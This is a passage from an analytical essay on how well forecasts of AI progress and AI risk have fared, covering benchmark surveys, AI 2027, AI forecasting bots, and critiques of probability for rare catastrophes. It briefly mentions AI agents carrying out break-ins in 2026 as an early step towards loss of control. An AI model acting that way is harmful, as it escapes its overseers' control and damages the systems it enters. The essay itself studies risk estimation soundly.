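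That may be right, but the test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a note beneath the post, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The question also counted the best result by any model, so luck could raise the score. If ten systems each had a true success rate of 14% and their results were independent, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would solve five or more. The question has therefore nearly resolved against the experts, but the result doesn't show very much about how far off they were.

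A larger test comes from a survey by AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared 421 people's forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2025. The first five rows of the table below are benchmarks related to AI research.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
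| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the main national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

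The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, but they look slightly better than they were when measured from the figures first shown to respondents. Those figures listed the FrontierMath score as 2%. OpenAI's o3 model had raised it to 24% around the time the survey opened, and the organisers updated the figures only some weeks later. Some respondents had reasoned that companies would hesitate to publish high Cybench scores because these would invite scrutiny.

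The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because its starting figure used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. By December, the three companies' true total was closer to $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold, which would have produced a forecast of roughly $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated starting figure therefore explains around 40% of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

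Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median answer was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score on these questions was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to conclude much. Many respondents had argued that models would not invent new kinds of biological threat. Epoch AI thinks this was correct, but these respondents had not expected models to give meaningful help to people with little training.

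Half of the people in this survey expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Those who expected this also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but over the year they were no more accurate than the other respondents. As in the 2022 tournament, near-term accuracy was almost no help in choosing between longer-term views.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Public predictions by well-known people have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts five settled predictions, of which only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true on time. The four it marks as missed were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the loudest claims, which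 tend to be extreme, so one in five is not an estimate of how often AI predictions come true. The verdict on agents is also debatable because it depends on what counts as joining the workforce.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' expectations over 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, since most of what they expected within six months happened within six to 18 months. Todd acknowledged that he had underestimated progress too, because it had already passed the trend projections he published for the end of 2026.

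Both verdicts on the companies can be right. Suppose one person predicts that something will happen within a year, another gives it a 5% chance of happening within two years, and it takes two years. The first prediction was false, and a single event can't refute the second, but a planner who acted on the first would have been better prepared. Company leaders rarely give the probabilities needed to score their forecasts properly.

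Experts have not always underestimated AI progress. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay, folding laundry and winning at the game Angry Birds. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later and found them "just right" overall, although some milestones came early and others, including laundry, had not been reached. The underestimates since then all come from one period of fast progress, so they are good evidence that forecasters adjusted too slowly to that period, but much weaker evidence that they will underestimate progress over the next few years. Doubling every AI forecast would have made the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and public concern worse, because they were already too high.

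### Grading AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two colleagues published *AI 2027*, the best-known detailed forecast of AI, as a story in April 2025. In it, AI systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027, then speed up AI research so much that superhuman systems follow within the year. They called it their best guess. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt quotes Alexander as saying that they also wanted to be concrete enough for people to call them totally wrong "and write their own thing". Lunt did so, registering a much slower forecast.

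When the authors published the story, 2027 was roughly their most likely single year for the decisive advances, but their medians were later, so they thought its events would probably not happen by the dates it gave. The most likely year is easy to confuse with the median. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, while thinking it 70% likely that the event comes after 2027.

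titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* criticizes in detail the models behind the dates. One model extrapolated METR's task horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman programmer. One version of it assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before, as in the OECD's fastest scenario.

The assumption matters because such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes T months, all later doublings, however many, finish within

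T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T.

Suppose T is 4.5 months and the target is a task that takes a person a month, or about 167 working hours. The accelerating curve reaches the target in about 24 months from a horizon of one hour, and in 39 months from a horizon of one second, which would describe a system with hardly any ability. Steady doubling would take 33 months from one hour and 86 months from one second. The accelerating curve therefore gives an early date almost regardless of what current systems can do.

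titotal objected that the authors had too little evidence for a curve with this property, that it fitted METR's past measurements badly, and that a graph they had circulated did not come from the model itself. The authors accepted some of the errors and revised their work. They defended the general shape of the curve on the grounds that a system able to do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, so growth must at some point outrun steady doubling. That is a reason to expect acceleration eventually. It does not say when acceleration starts, and the forecast depended on that.

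Later measurements supported the scenario on speed. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reported that AI's progress in writing software over the previous three to five months had been faster than it expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought a fully automated programmer would need from three years of human work to one. At his new rate, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. These updates don't settle the dispute over whether the trend is accelerating, because a faster but steady trend would look much the same over a few months.

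The authors have also compared the scenario with events. They first estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the story, and later about 75%. At 65%, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman programmer would become about 35, moving that event from March 2027 to March 2028. At 75%, they would become about 31, moving it to about the end of October 2027. This calculation is too simple, because AI speeds up its own development in the story, so early delays would lead to longer ones.

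The 65% figure is a pace, not a probability, and it is weak evidence about the authors' calibration. An author who expected the superhuman programmer a year later than in the story was already expecting a pace of about 66%, so the first grade would have matched his beliefs almost exactly. An author whose median was five years later would have expected much slower progress than the grade found. Both would have written the same story, so grading it can't distinguish between them. The grade also depends on which measures are averaged. The authors chose these themselves, and most of them rise and fall with the same underlying progress.

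The grading is useful for testing whether AI 2027 described the direction and rough speed of events better than its rivals did. It has so far done well on that narrower question. A reader who took it literally would have expected events too early, but by less than many of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected them too late. Lunt's forecast for the end of 2027 will allow one such comparison.

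Forecasters who want to learn about their calibration have to attach probabilities to separate claims. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a simple design. For each of five areas, including video, mathematics and game play, it names one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. One year's results are weak evidence of calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with five independent forecasts at 80% would see all five come true about a third of the time, and three or fewer about a quarter of the time. The record would start to be informative after several years of the same exercise.

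### How accuracy changes with distance

Most of these forecasts covered no more than three years, while the largest questions about AI extend to 2050 or 2100. Good forecasters do keep their advantage for most of a year. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

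Evidence on forecasts more than a few years ahead is scarce, because someone has to record the probabilities and then wait for the outcomes. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) scored judgments from 1988 and 1997 about whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons. On borders, they had no advantage even at short range, and accuracy fell faster with time than it did on nuclear weapons.

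So expert judgment can have some value over 25 years, which the strongest sceptics of long-range forecasting deny. But Tetlock and colleagues had deliberately chosen things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Most countries without nuclear weapons in 1988 still have none, and someone who knew the few serious candidates could do well, whereas AI forecasters have no equivalent list of candidates. Tetlock and colleagues also showed that single events could change the result. The specialists' lead grew when the forecasts were rescored as if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and vanished when they were rescored as if there had been a nuclear war.

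The often-cited finding that experts are no better than laypeople at predicting AI rests on a mistake. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and reported in 2012 that those of experts and non-experts looked the same. Grace (2016) explained the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and both men agreed, but Sarma and colleagues repeated the finding in RAND's 2026 review.

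The data had no column for whether someone was an expert. To separate experts from non-experts, Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column headed "expert authority", which marked predictions that rested on an expert's unexplained opinion, whether the expert or someone else made the prediction. An AI researcher who gave detailed reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups.

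Armstrong later sorted the predictions by profession and found clear differences, though the data were very sparse. Of the people working specifically on AGI, 54% predicted it would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers, 47% of futurists and 13% of everyone else. This correction doesn't show that experts predict better, because neither version of the analysis compared predictions with outcomes. They could show only whether experts and laypeople give different dates.

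Long-range forecasts can be checked in one way before their outcomes are known. A forecaster who uses her information well should not be able to predict which way her own forecast will move, because if she expected news that would shorten her estimate, she should shorten it now. Forecasts in recent surveys of AI researchers have not met this standard. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart, to 2047. The date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts from markets and from models based on computing power have also moved earlier.

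Sarma and colleagues argue that the agreement between methods strengthens the case for earlier dates. It does, but the estimates all shifted in response to the same burst of progress, so they are not independent. A single large shift is also consistent with good forecasting, since real surprises happen. If the next few surveys keep moving in the same direction, that will be much clearer evidence that researchers are adjusting too slowly, and it will be available decades before 2047.

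### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2024, language models have become much better at forecasting. ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced, continually gives models new questions about events that have not yet happened, so the answers can't be in their training data. It generates some questions automatically from data series such as share prices and takes others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

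In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters and was the first to rank above them on market questions. FRI cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment for the difference between old and new questions, and that adjustment becomes less reliable over time. FRI planned to collect new answers from superforecasters in the autumn.

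Market questions pose another difficulty because a system that is given the market's price could be about as accurate as the market, without any skill, by copying it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. The result covers both people and machines, and it leaves open whether either group added anything to the information already in the price.

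Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the outcome, made similar objections. Its *Not So Fast* argued that some market questions were really data look-ups, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Its earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that the questions resolved so far were mostly the shortest-range ones. Both points are fair despite the company's interest, and the second is more serious for anyone hoping to use these systems on long-range risks.

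AI systems compete against people in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September an AI won for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place, and The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that they took the top two places. Preseen's system dropped out of the top five.

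A contest of about fifty questions with hundreds of entrants rewards luck and bold guesses as well as skill. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Less specialised systems still finish well below the leaders. In the spring cup, the highest-ranked of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, according to Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026*.

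Metaculus's FutureEval series is a stricter comparison because a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the figures up to spring 2026.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
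| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points in summer, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. The last interval in the table is a rough calculation from that p-value. It is wider than the spring interval, so the summer result leaves more uncertainty about which team is better, even though the gap was smaller. The improvement since 2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

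Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten. A ministry that buys forecasts from an ordinary chatbot may get less accurate forecasts than the winners produced.

### Conditional, long-range and rare events

Planners most need kinds of forecasts that these contests rarely include, such as conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier FRI tested language models on conditional questions. The models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they had not fully learned the concept of a condition. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought the models were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and would not guess how the models compared with an average intelligent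 person.

Some researchers are now using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to test forecasts of cause and effect. In the real world, nobody can rerun an election to see how the economy would have done under the other party. In the game, a researcher can load a saved position, change one decision and play on from there many times, which gives the true distribution of outcomes under each choice. A model that can't distinguish a condition from a cause in Freeciv is unlikely to do so for AI policy. Success in the game would be less informative than failure, because the rules are fixed and the model may know them.

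Nobody has yet tested language models on long-range forecasts. The systems that now match professionals have existed for only months, so none of their ten-year forecasts can have resolved. Testing them on past decades is unreliable because their training data describes what happened. Their record is even shorter than the human one, which includes the 25-year judgments that Tetlock and colleagues scored.

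AI systems could help with rare events by producing forecasts in bulk. Checking very small probabilities takes thousands of independent questions, far more than a panel of experts would answer carefully. A model could answer them all in a day, on subjects from dam failures to bank runs, and researchers could check the results a year later. That would show whether the model's small probabilities are generally reliable. Applying them to an AI catastrophe would be harder, because there is no base rate or market price to copy.

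AI forecasters may be especially weak at predicting progress in AI. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a group of unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some of the researchers he consulted doubted that this pattern needs a special explanation. Some events with a 5% chance do happen, and a list of forecasting failures compiled afterwards leaves out the unlikely AI milestones that never arrived. To settle the matter, an organiser would have to fix a list of milestones in advance, collect probabilities for all of them from people and AI systems, and score every forecast, whether or not the milestone was reached.

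## The radical-uncertainty critique and the replies to it

Forecasters keep misjudging AI, which would not surprise the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), they argue that people should not state probabilities for most important decisions. Their argument has several premises, and a reader can accept some without the others.

### The odds before the bin Laden raid

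In spring 2011, President Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. After the intelligence failures over Iraq, American analysts had to state their confidence as probabilities. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, an extract from the book, Kay lists the estimates that Obama heard. The CIA team leader was 95% certain that bin Laden was there, most advisers said about 80%, and some said 40% or even 30%. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. These figures come from the journalist Mark Bowden. Another writer, Peter Bergen, described a similar spread, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014).

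At a meeting about whether Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound, Obama said, "This is 50-50." He later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Kay and King think he meant only that he had to decide without knowing. Friedman and Zeckhauser think he had concluded that the odds were about even, and they argue that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into one number.

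The simple average of 95%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30% is 61%. Whether that average is useful depends on the stakes. If a failed raid would have been as bad as a successful one was good, Obama should have gone ahead at any probability above 50%, and the spread of opinion mattered a great deal because the estimates fell on both sides of that threshold. If success was four times as good as failure would have been bad, the threshold was 20%, and even the most doubtful adviser's estimate of 30% would have justified going ahead.

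The average does hide how much the estimate might change with more information. Another month of surveillance might have moved it to 95% or to 10%, which would have made waiting valuable, or it might have changed nothing. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that advisers say how far their estimates could shift as new information arrives, which would have met much of Obama's complaint without giving up numbers. Bin Laden was in the compound, but that single outcome favours the adviser who said 95% over the one who said 30% by only about three to one.

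### What a bet can measure

Kay and King's first premise is that radical uncertainty differs from resolvable uncertainty. NYU Stern's *Radical Uncertainty*, a summary of their book, gives actuarial tables and roulette wheels as examples of the resolvable kind. Kay and King see no basis for assigning a probability when uncertainty is radical.

Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage had answered this decades earlier by treating a probability as a person's degree of belief, which her choices reveal. For example, a ticket might pay £100 if AI causes a disaster by 2050. If she would be equally willing to buy or sell it for £10, her probability of such a disaster is 10%.

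Her prices must also be consistent with each other. If she sells the disaster ticket for £10 and a no-disaster ticket for £80, an opponent can buy both for £90 and collect £100 whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. She can prevent it only by making the two prices add up to £100, just as the axioms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* require the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. The argument doesn't rely on past cases, so it also applies to events without precedent.

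The Dutch book argument also doesn't establish which price is right. Someone who gives an AI disaster a probability of 0.001% and someone who gives it 90% can both be coherent. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek's remark that such loose rules allow beliefs "we would normally call crazy". John Norton, a philosopher of science, objects in *Not Bayes* that the argument's assumptions already contain the axioms they are supposed to prove. One such assumption is that the bettor will buy and sell at the same price. If she would buy the ticket for £2 or less, sell it for £20 or more, and refuse anything in between, nobody can force a sure loss on her. Kay and King could call that the sensible attitude to an AI disaster.

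However, a government can't avoid choosing a policy as easily as a person can decline a bet. If it can spend £10 million to prevent a £1 billion loss and declines, it is acting as if the chance of the loss were below 1%. Every choice implies some weighting in this sense, but a single choice only sets a limit on the implied probability. The government might believe the chance is 0.9% or zero, and it might also have declined because of an election or a tight budget. So Kay and King are right that people often have no definite number in mind, but people still have to weigh how likely the loss is.

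### Small worlds and large ones

Savage called a decision a "small world" when someone has listed every option and outcome. Blueprint's *Revisiting subjective probabilities* explains that Kay and King contrast small worlds with the large ones people live in, and accuse economists of using small-world methods in both. Savage himself thought it absurd to plan a whole life by listing every possible future. His defenders can reply that all reasoning simplifies, including reasoning from a story about what is happening. A scenario set is a small world that planners build on purpose. How badly the simplification misleads them is a practical question that can't be settled from Savage's axioms.

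Another premise is that the process producing events keeps changing, partly because people respond to what they expect, so past frequencies may be a poor guide to future ones. The best reply is evidence from the IARPA tournament, which tested forecasts of world politics, where conditions also change. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, report that over four years and more than 400 questions, the winning team outperformed a control group, competing research teams and a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information, with Brier scores 25% to 70% lower. Arbitrary probabilities could not have produced these scores. But the organisers had chosen questions that would resolve soon and that looked between 10% and 90% likely, so Kay and King could accept all the results and still reject assigning probabilities to events in 2050.

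They also argue that nobody can list all the outcomes. NYU Stern gives the example that in 2000 not even Steve Jobs knew what a smartphone was. Next Big Idea Club's *Radical Uncertainty* adds Covid-19, since people knew that pandemics were possible but not when or where one would start, or which virus would cause it. The Covid-19 example differs from the smartphone one because a forecaster in 2018 could estimate the chance of a deadly pandemic without naming the virus, and a planner could stock masks based on that estimate.

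A broadly worded question might even have covered the smartphone. Someone in 2000 could have asked whether most adults in rich countries would go online through a pocket device by 2015. But someone has to think of the question first. An "other" category covers what nobody thought of, but people give such categories too low a probability, as the experiment with car faults showed. A ministry also can't prepare in detail for an event that nobody has specified.

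### Stories in place of numbers

Kay and King advise decision-makers to ask first "What is going on here?", then choose the explanation that best fits the facts and let other people challenge it. This approach has an advantage when advisers disagree, as Obama's did about the compound. Those who said 95% and 30% presumably had different explanations for what they saw there, and he could learn more from those explanations than from the two numbers.

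Kay and King give an example of the danger of relying on a narrative when, in a note to the extract, they blame the failures in Iraq on a prevailing one that too few people were able to challenge. Numerical probabilities can help by exposing disagreement. If two advisers had both told Obama that bin Laden was "quite possibly" in the compound, he would have thought they agreed. Their disagreement is clear when one adviser says 30% and her team leader has said 95%. A detailed story can also mislead people through the conjunction fallacy.

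*Radical uncertainty and pragmatism* proposes a third course, "learning by doing", in which a government takes a limited step, watches the result and adjusts. Its example is the Biden administration's strategy in the first years after Russia invaded Ukraine. This approach works when the early steps do little harm and reveal the danger in time. It would work badly for the release of a dangerous open-weight AI model, because nobody can recall the copies.

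### Whether it happens and how much it costs

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, accepts probability theory but argues that forecasters often estimate the wrong quantity. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who tells his boss that the market will probably go up. The boss is furious to find that the trader has bet on a fall. The trader sees no contradiction, because a rise was more likely but a fall could be enormous.

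Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, applied the point to Covid-19. In one illustrative skewed distribution, 85% of outcomes fall below the average and half fall below 13% of it, so a correct forecast of the average would usually look too high. Heavier tails also make the average harder to estimate. If a fifth of the cases account for 80% of the total, it takes about 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations would for a bell curve. They concluded that forecasting a single number for a pandemic violates both common sense and probability theory. They also called superforecasting a "masquerade", because tournaments score yes-or-no questions while the damage from a disaster has no fixed size.

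For a loss X and a threshold K, the expected loss from events above the threshold is

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards.

The first term is the chance of crossing the threshold multiplied by the loss at the threshold. A yes-or-no forecast provides only this term. The second term covers everything beyond the threshold, and it can be much larger when the tail is heavy.

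Suppose forecasters give a 5% chance that an AI-driven cyberattack will cost more than $1 billion next year. Suppose also that the chance of the cost exceeding a larger sum falls as a power, α, of that sum.

| | Thinner tail (α = 3) | Heavier tail (α = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss above $1 billion | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of a loss above $10 billion | 0.005% | 0.4% |
| Average loss, if above $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $11 billion |
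| Expected loss from such attacks | $75 million | $550 million |

The 5% forecast is exactly right in both columns, but a government that has to pay for the damage should expect it to cost seven times as much in the second. If the chance in the second column fell to 4%, the expected loss would still be $440 million, but anyone who looked only at the yes-or-no forecast would then think the second world safer than the first.

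The $550 million is too high because the formula includes losses larger than the world economy. Capping the loss at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, reduces the figure to about $390 million, which is still five times the figure in the other column.

Forecasters can respond by asking about several thresholds, because the two columns agree at $1 billion but differ eightyfold at $10 billion. Taleb replies that reproducing an open-ended loss exactly would take an infinite series of bets. A few bets would be enough for most budgets, provided the forecasters can tell a probability of 0.4% from one of 0.005%. Checking even the higher figure is slow, because about 750 independent questions would have to pass without an event before anyone could reject 0.4% at the usual 5% significance level.

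### The exchange between Taleb and Tetlock

In the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Tetlock and colleagues answered that they had never tried to estimate tails. Intelligence agencies had asked for better short-range probabilities and got them. They compared dismissing that work to dismissing a method that improves eyesight by 30% because people still can't see predators miles away.

They also separated the forecaster's job from the decision-maker's. Better forecasters raise fewer false alarms for the same number of real threats caught, and the decision-maker then chooses how many false alarms to accept. In their illustration, loosely based on tournament data, catching 84% of real threats means raising the alarm in 50% of harmless cases with superforecasters and 67% with ordinary forecasters. On this view, Taleb's advice is to accept more false alarms when ruin is possible, which is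 compatible with wanting better forecasters.

Tetlock and colleagues' most effective argument concerns precaution. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo had conceded that some warnings are frivolous, and had limited their advice to risks that spread and multiply through a whole system. Tetlock and colleagues pointed out that somebody still has to decide which stories of systemic ruin to dismiss. Critics have told such stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. Anyone who dismisses them is judging them improbable, and anyone who never dismisses such stories gives a veto to whoever can imagine the worst outcome. This argument shows that people need to judge small probabilities, but not that anyone does it well. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this, and say there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to fall towards zero as events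 become rarer.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) were not persuaded. In *The Probability Conflation*, they argued that skill at forecasting whether a threshold will be crossed gives no information about the expected loss beyond it. They also worked out how errors in the probability translate into errors in the size of the loss. With a tail like the one Cirillo and Taleb estimated for epidemics, a tenfold error in a probability corresponds to a roughly fortyfold error in the size of the event with that probability. With a tail exponent (α) of 3, it corresponds to only about a twofold error. Taleb, Richman and colleagues also asked whether changing the estimated probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would matter in any practical situation.

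The claim that a yes-or-no forecast gives "no information" is too strong. In the table, raising the chance from 5% to 10% doubles the expected loss in both columns, so a good forecast supplies one of the two things a planner needs. The question about 15% and 17% is fairer, because that change matters only to someone whose threshold for acting lies between the two. Tetlock and colleagues had asked what a prudent president would have done in autumn 2019 on seeing the chance of a pandemic in 2020 rise from 1% to 10%. That larger increase would make many more precautions worthwhile, although nobody has shown that forecasters could have made the adjustment reliably.

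Taleb's alternative is to fit a curve to the worst past events. That can't be done for AI disasters, so neither side has a method with a track record for them.

### Plausible, probable or surprising

James Derbyshire, a British specialist in scenario planning, wants planners to leave probabilities out. In *The siren call of probability* (2017), he argues that subjective probabilities have much the same weaknesses as observed frequencies. Derbyshire and Morgan (2022) explain one of these weaknesses in *Is seeking certainty in climate sensitivity measures counterproductive*. To use Bayes's rule, a planner has to list every possibility at the start. Any possibility she omits has a starting probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it, because the rule multiplies by the starting probability.

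If a forecaster adds a scenario later, she has to take probability away from the others. Suppose she has given slow, moderate and rapid AI progress 39%, 47% and 14%, and then adds a fourth scenario at 20%. Scaling down the first three gives 31%, 38% and 11%. Derbyshire and Morgan fear that policymakers will then overlook an extreme scenario whose weight has shrunk only because the list grew. They add that holding some probability in reserve doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how much to hold. And by the time enough evidence arrives to correct the weights, it may be too late to act.

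The fear is reasonable, but the harm comes from officials who ignore any scenario below a fixed percentage, however much damage it would do. If the fourth scenario deserves 20%, the weights on the first three were too high, and lowering them corrects a mistake.

Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, prefers the economist G. L. S. Shackle's measure of how surprised a person would be if something happened. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, so ten scenarios can all be unsurprising, and adding an eleventh doesn't change the ratings of the other ten. This suits a planner who wants a policy that survives every scenario, but is much less helpful to one who can prepare for only three of the eleven.

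Scenario planners in Derbyshire's tradition usually ask for futures that are plausible rather than probable. One objection is that they still make probability judgements but leave them unstated. A team that writes four plausible scenarios has rejected others, many of them because they seemed too unlikely. Readers may then treat the four as equally likely, or guess which one the team thinks most likely.

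Derbyshire's later research supports this objection. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, showed 264 people diagrams of the forces behind Covid deaths and British house prices. Each person saw the figures for August 2021 and gave a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for house prices in August 2022. One group had to give "probable" values, another "plausible" ones and a third "surprising" ones. For house prices, the average gap between high and low was about £76,000 for probable values, £91,000 for plausible ones and £193,000 for surprising ones.

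Derbyshire and colleagues' results do not clearly support their conclusion that people understand "plausible" and "probable" in much the same way, and that asking for plausible futures therefore does little to stretch their thinking. The plausible range was about a fifth wider than the probable range for house prices, a difference that was just statistically significant. It was about 40% wider for Covid deaths, but answers varied so much that this difference was not significant. The participants were also members of the public recruited online, not planners. The word "surprising" had a much larger effect, and an organiser could easily ask for surprising scenarios first and their probabilities afterwards. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* likewise argues that the field should stop treating plausibility and probability as an either/or choice.

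### Extinction probabilities in AI policy

The best-known version of this critique for AI is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024 by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They object on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the release of open AI models, owes those people a justification they could not reasonably reject. They do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, but they say a forecaster can justify one in only three ways, and that all three fail for human extinction.

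An *inductive* estimate relies on a reference class of similar past cases. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers an insurer uses for comparison, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is informative about building a superintelligent system or losing control of it. They quote Tetlock's defence of reference classes, in which he argues that even a Greek exit from the euro belonged to several, such as failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. They accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but consider extinction by AI far more unusual than any event he discusses.

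The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have weakened the critics' case a little, because they help forecasters estimate the chance of one early step towards a loss of control. The later steps, from a break-in to human extinction, still have no reference class.

A *deductive* estimate comes from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often a civilisation-ending one should occur. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of technological progress and governance. Bates, among others, built a model anyway. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* combines a series of conditional probabilities, allows each to vary over several orders of magnitude, and reaches a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Unlike a bare number, a model like this lets critics dispute individual steps, but its inputs are still judgments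 and face the same objection.

Bates also warned that averages mislead when the inputs are so uncertain, and thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%. That is useful to researchers who hope to find out whether the risk is high or low, but a government that has to act before they find out should use the average. If the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, the chance of catastrophe is about 5%, even though neither possible value is close to that.

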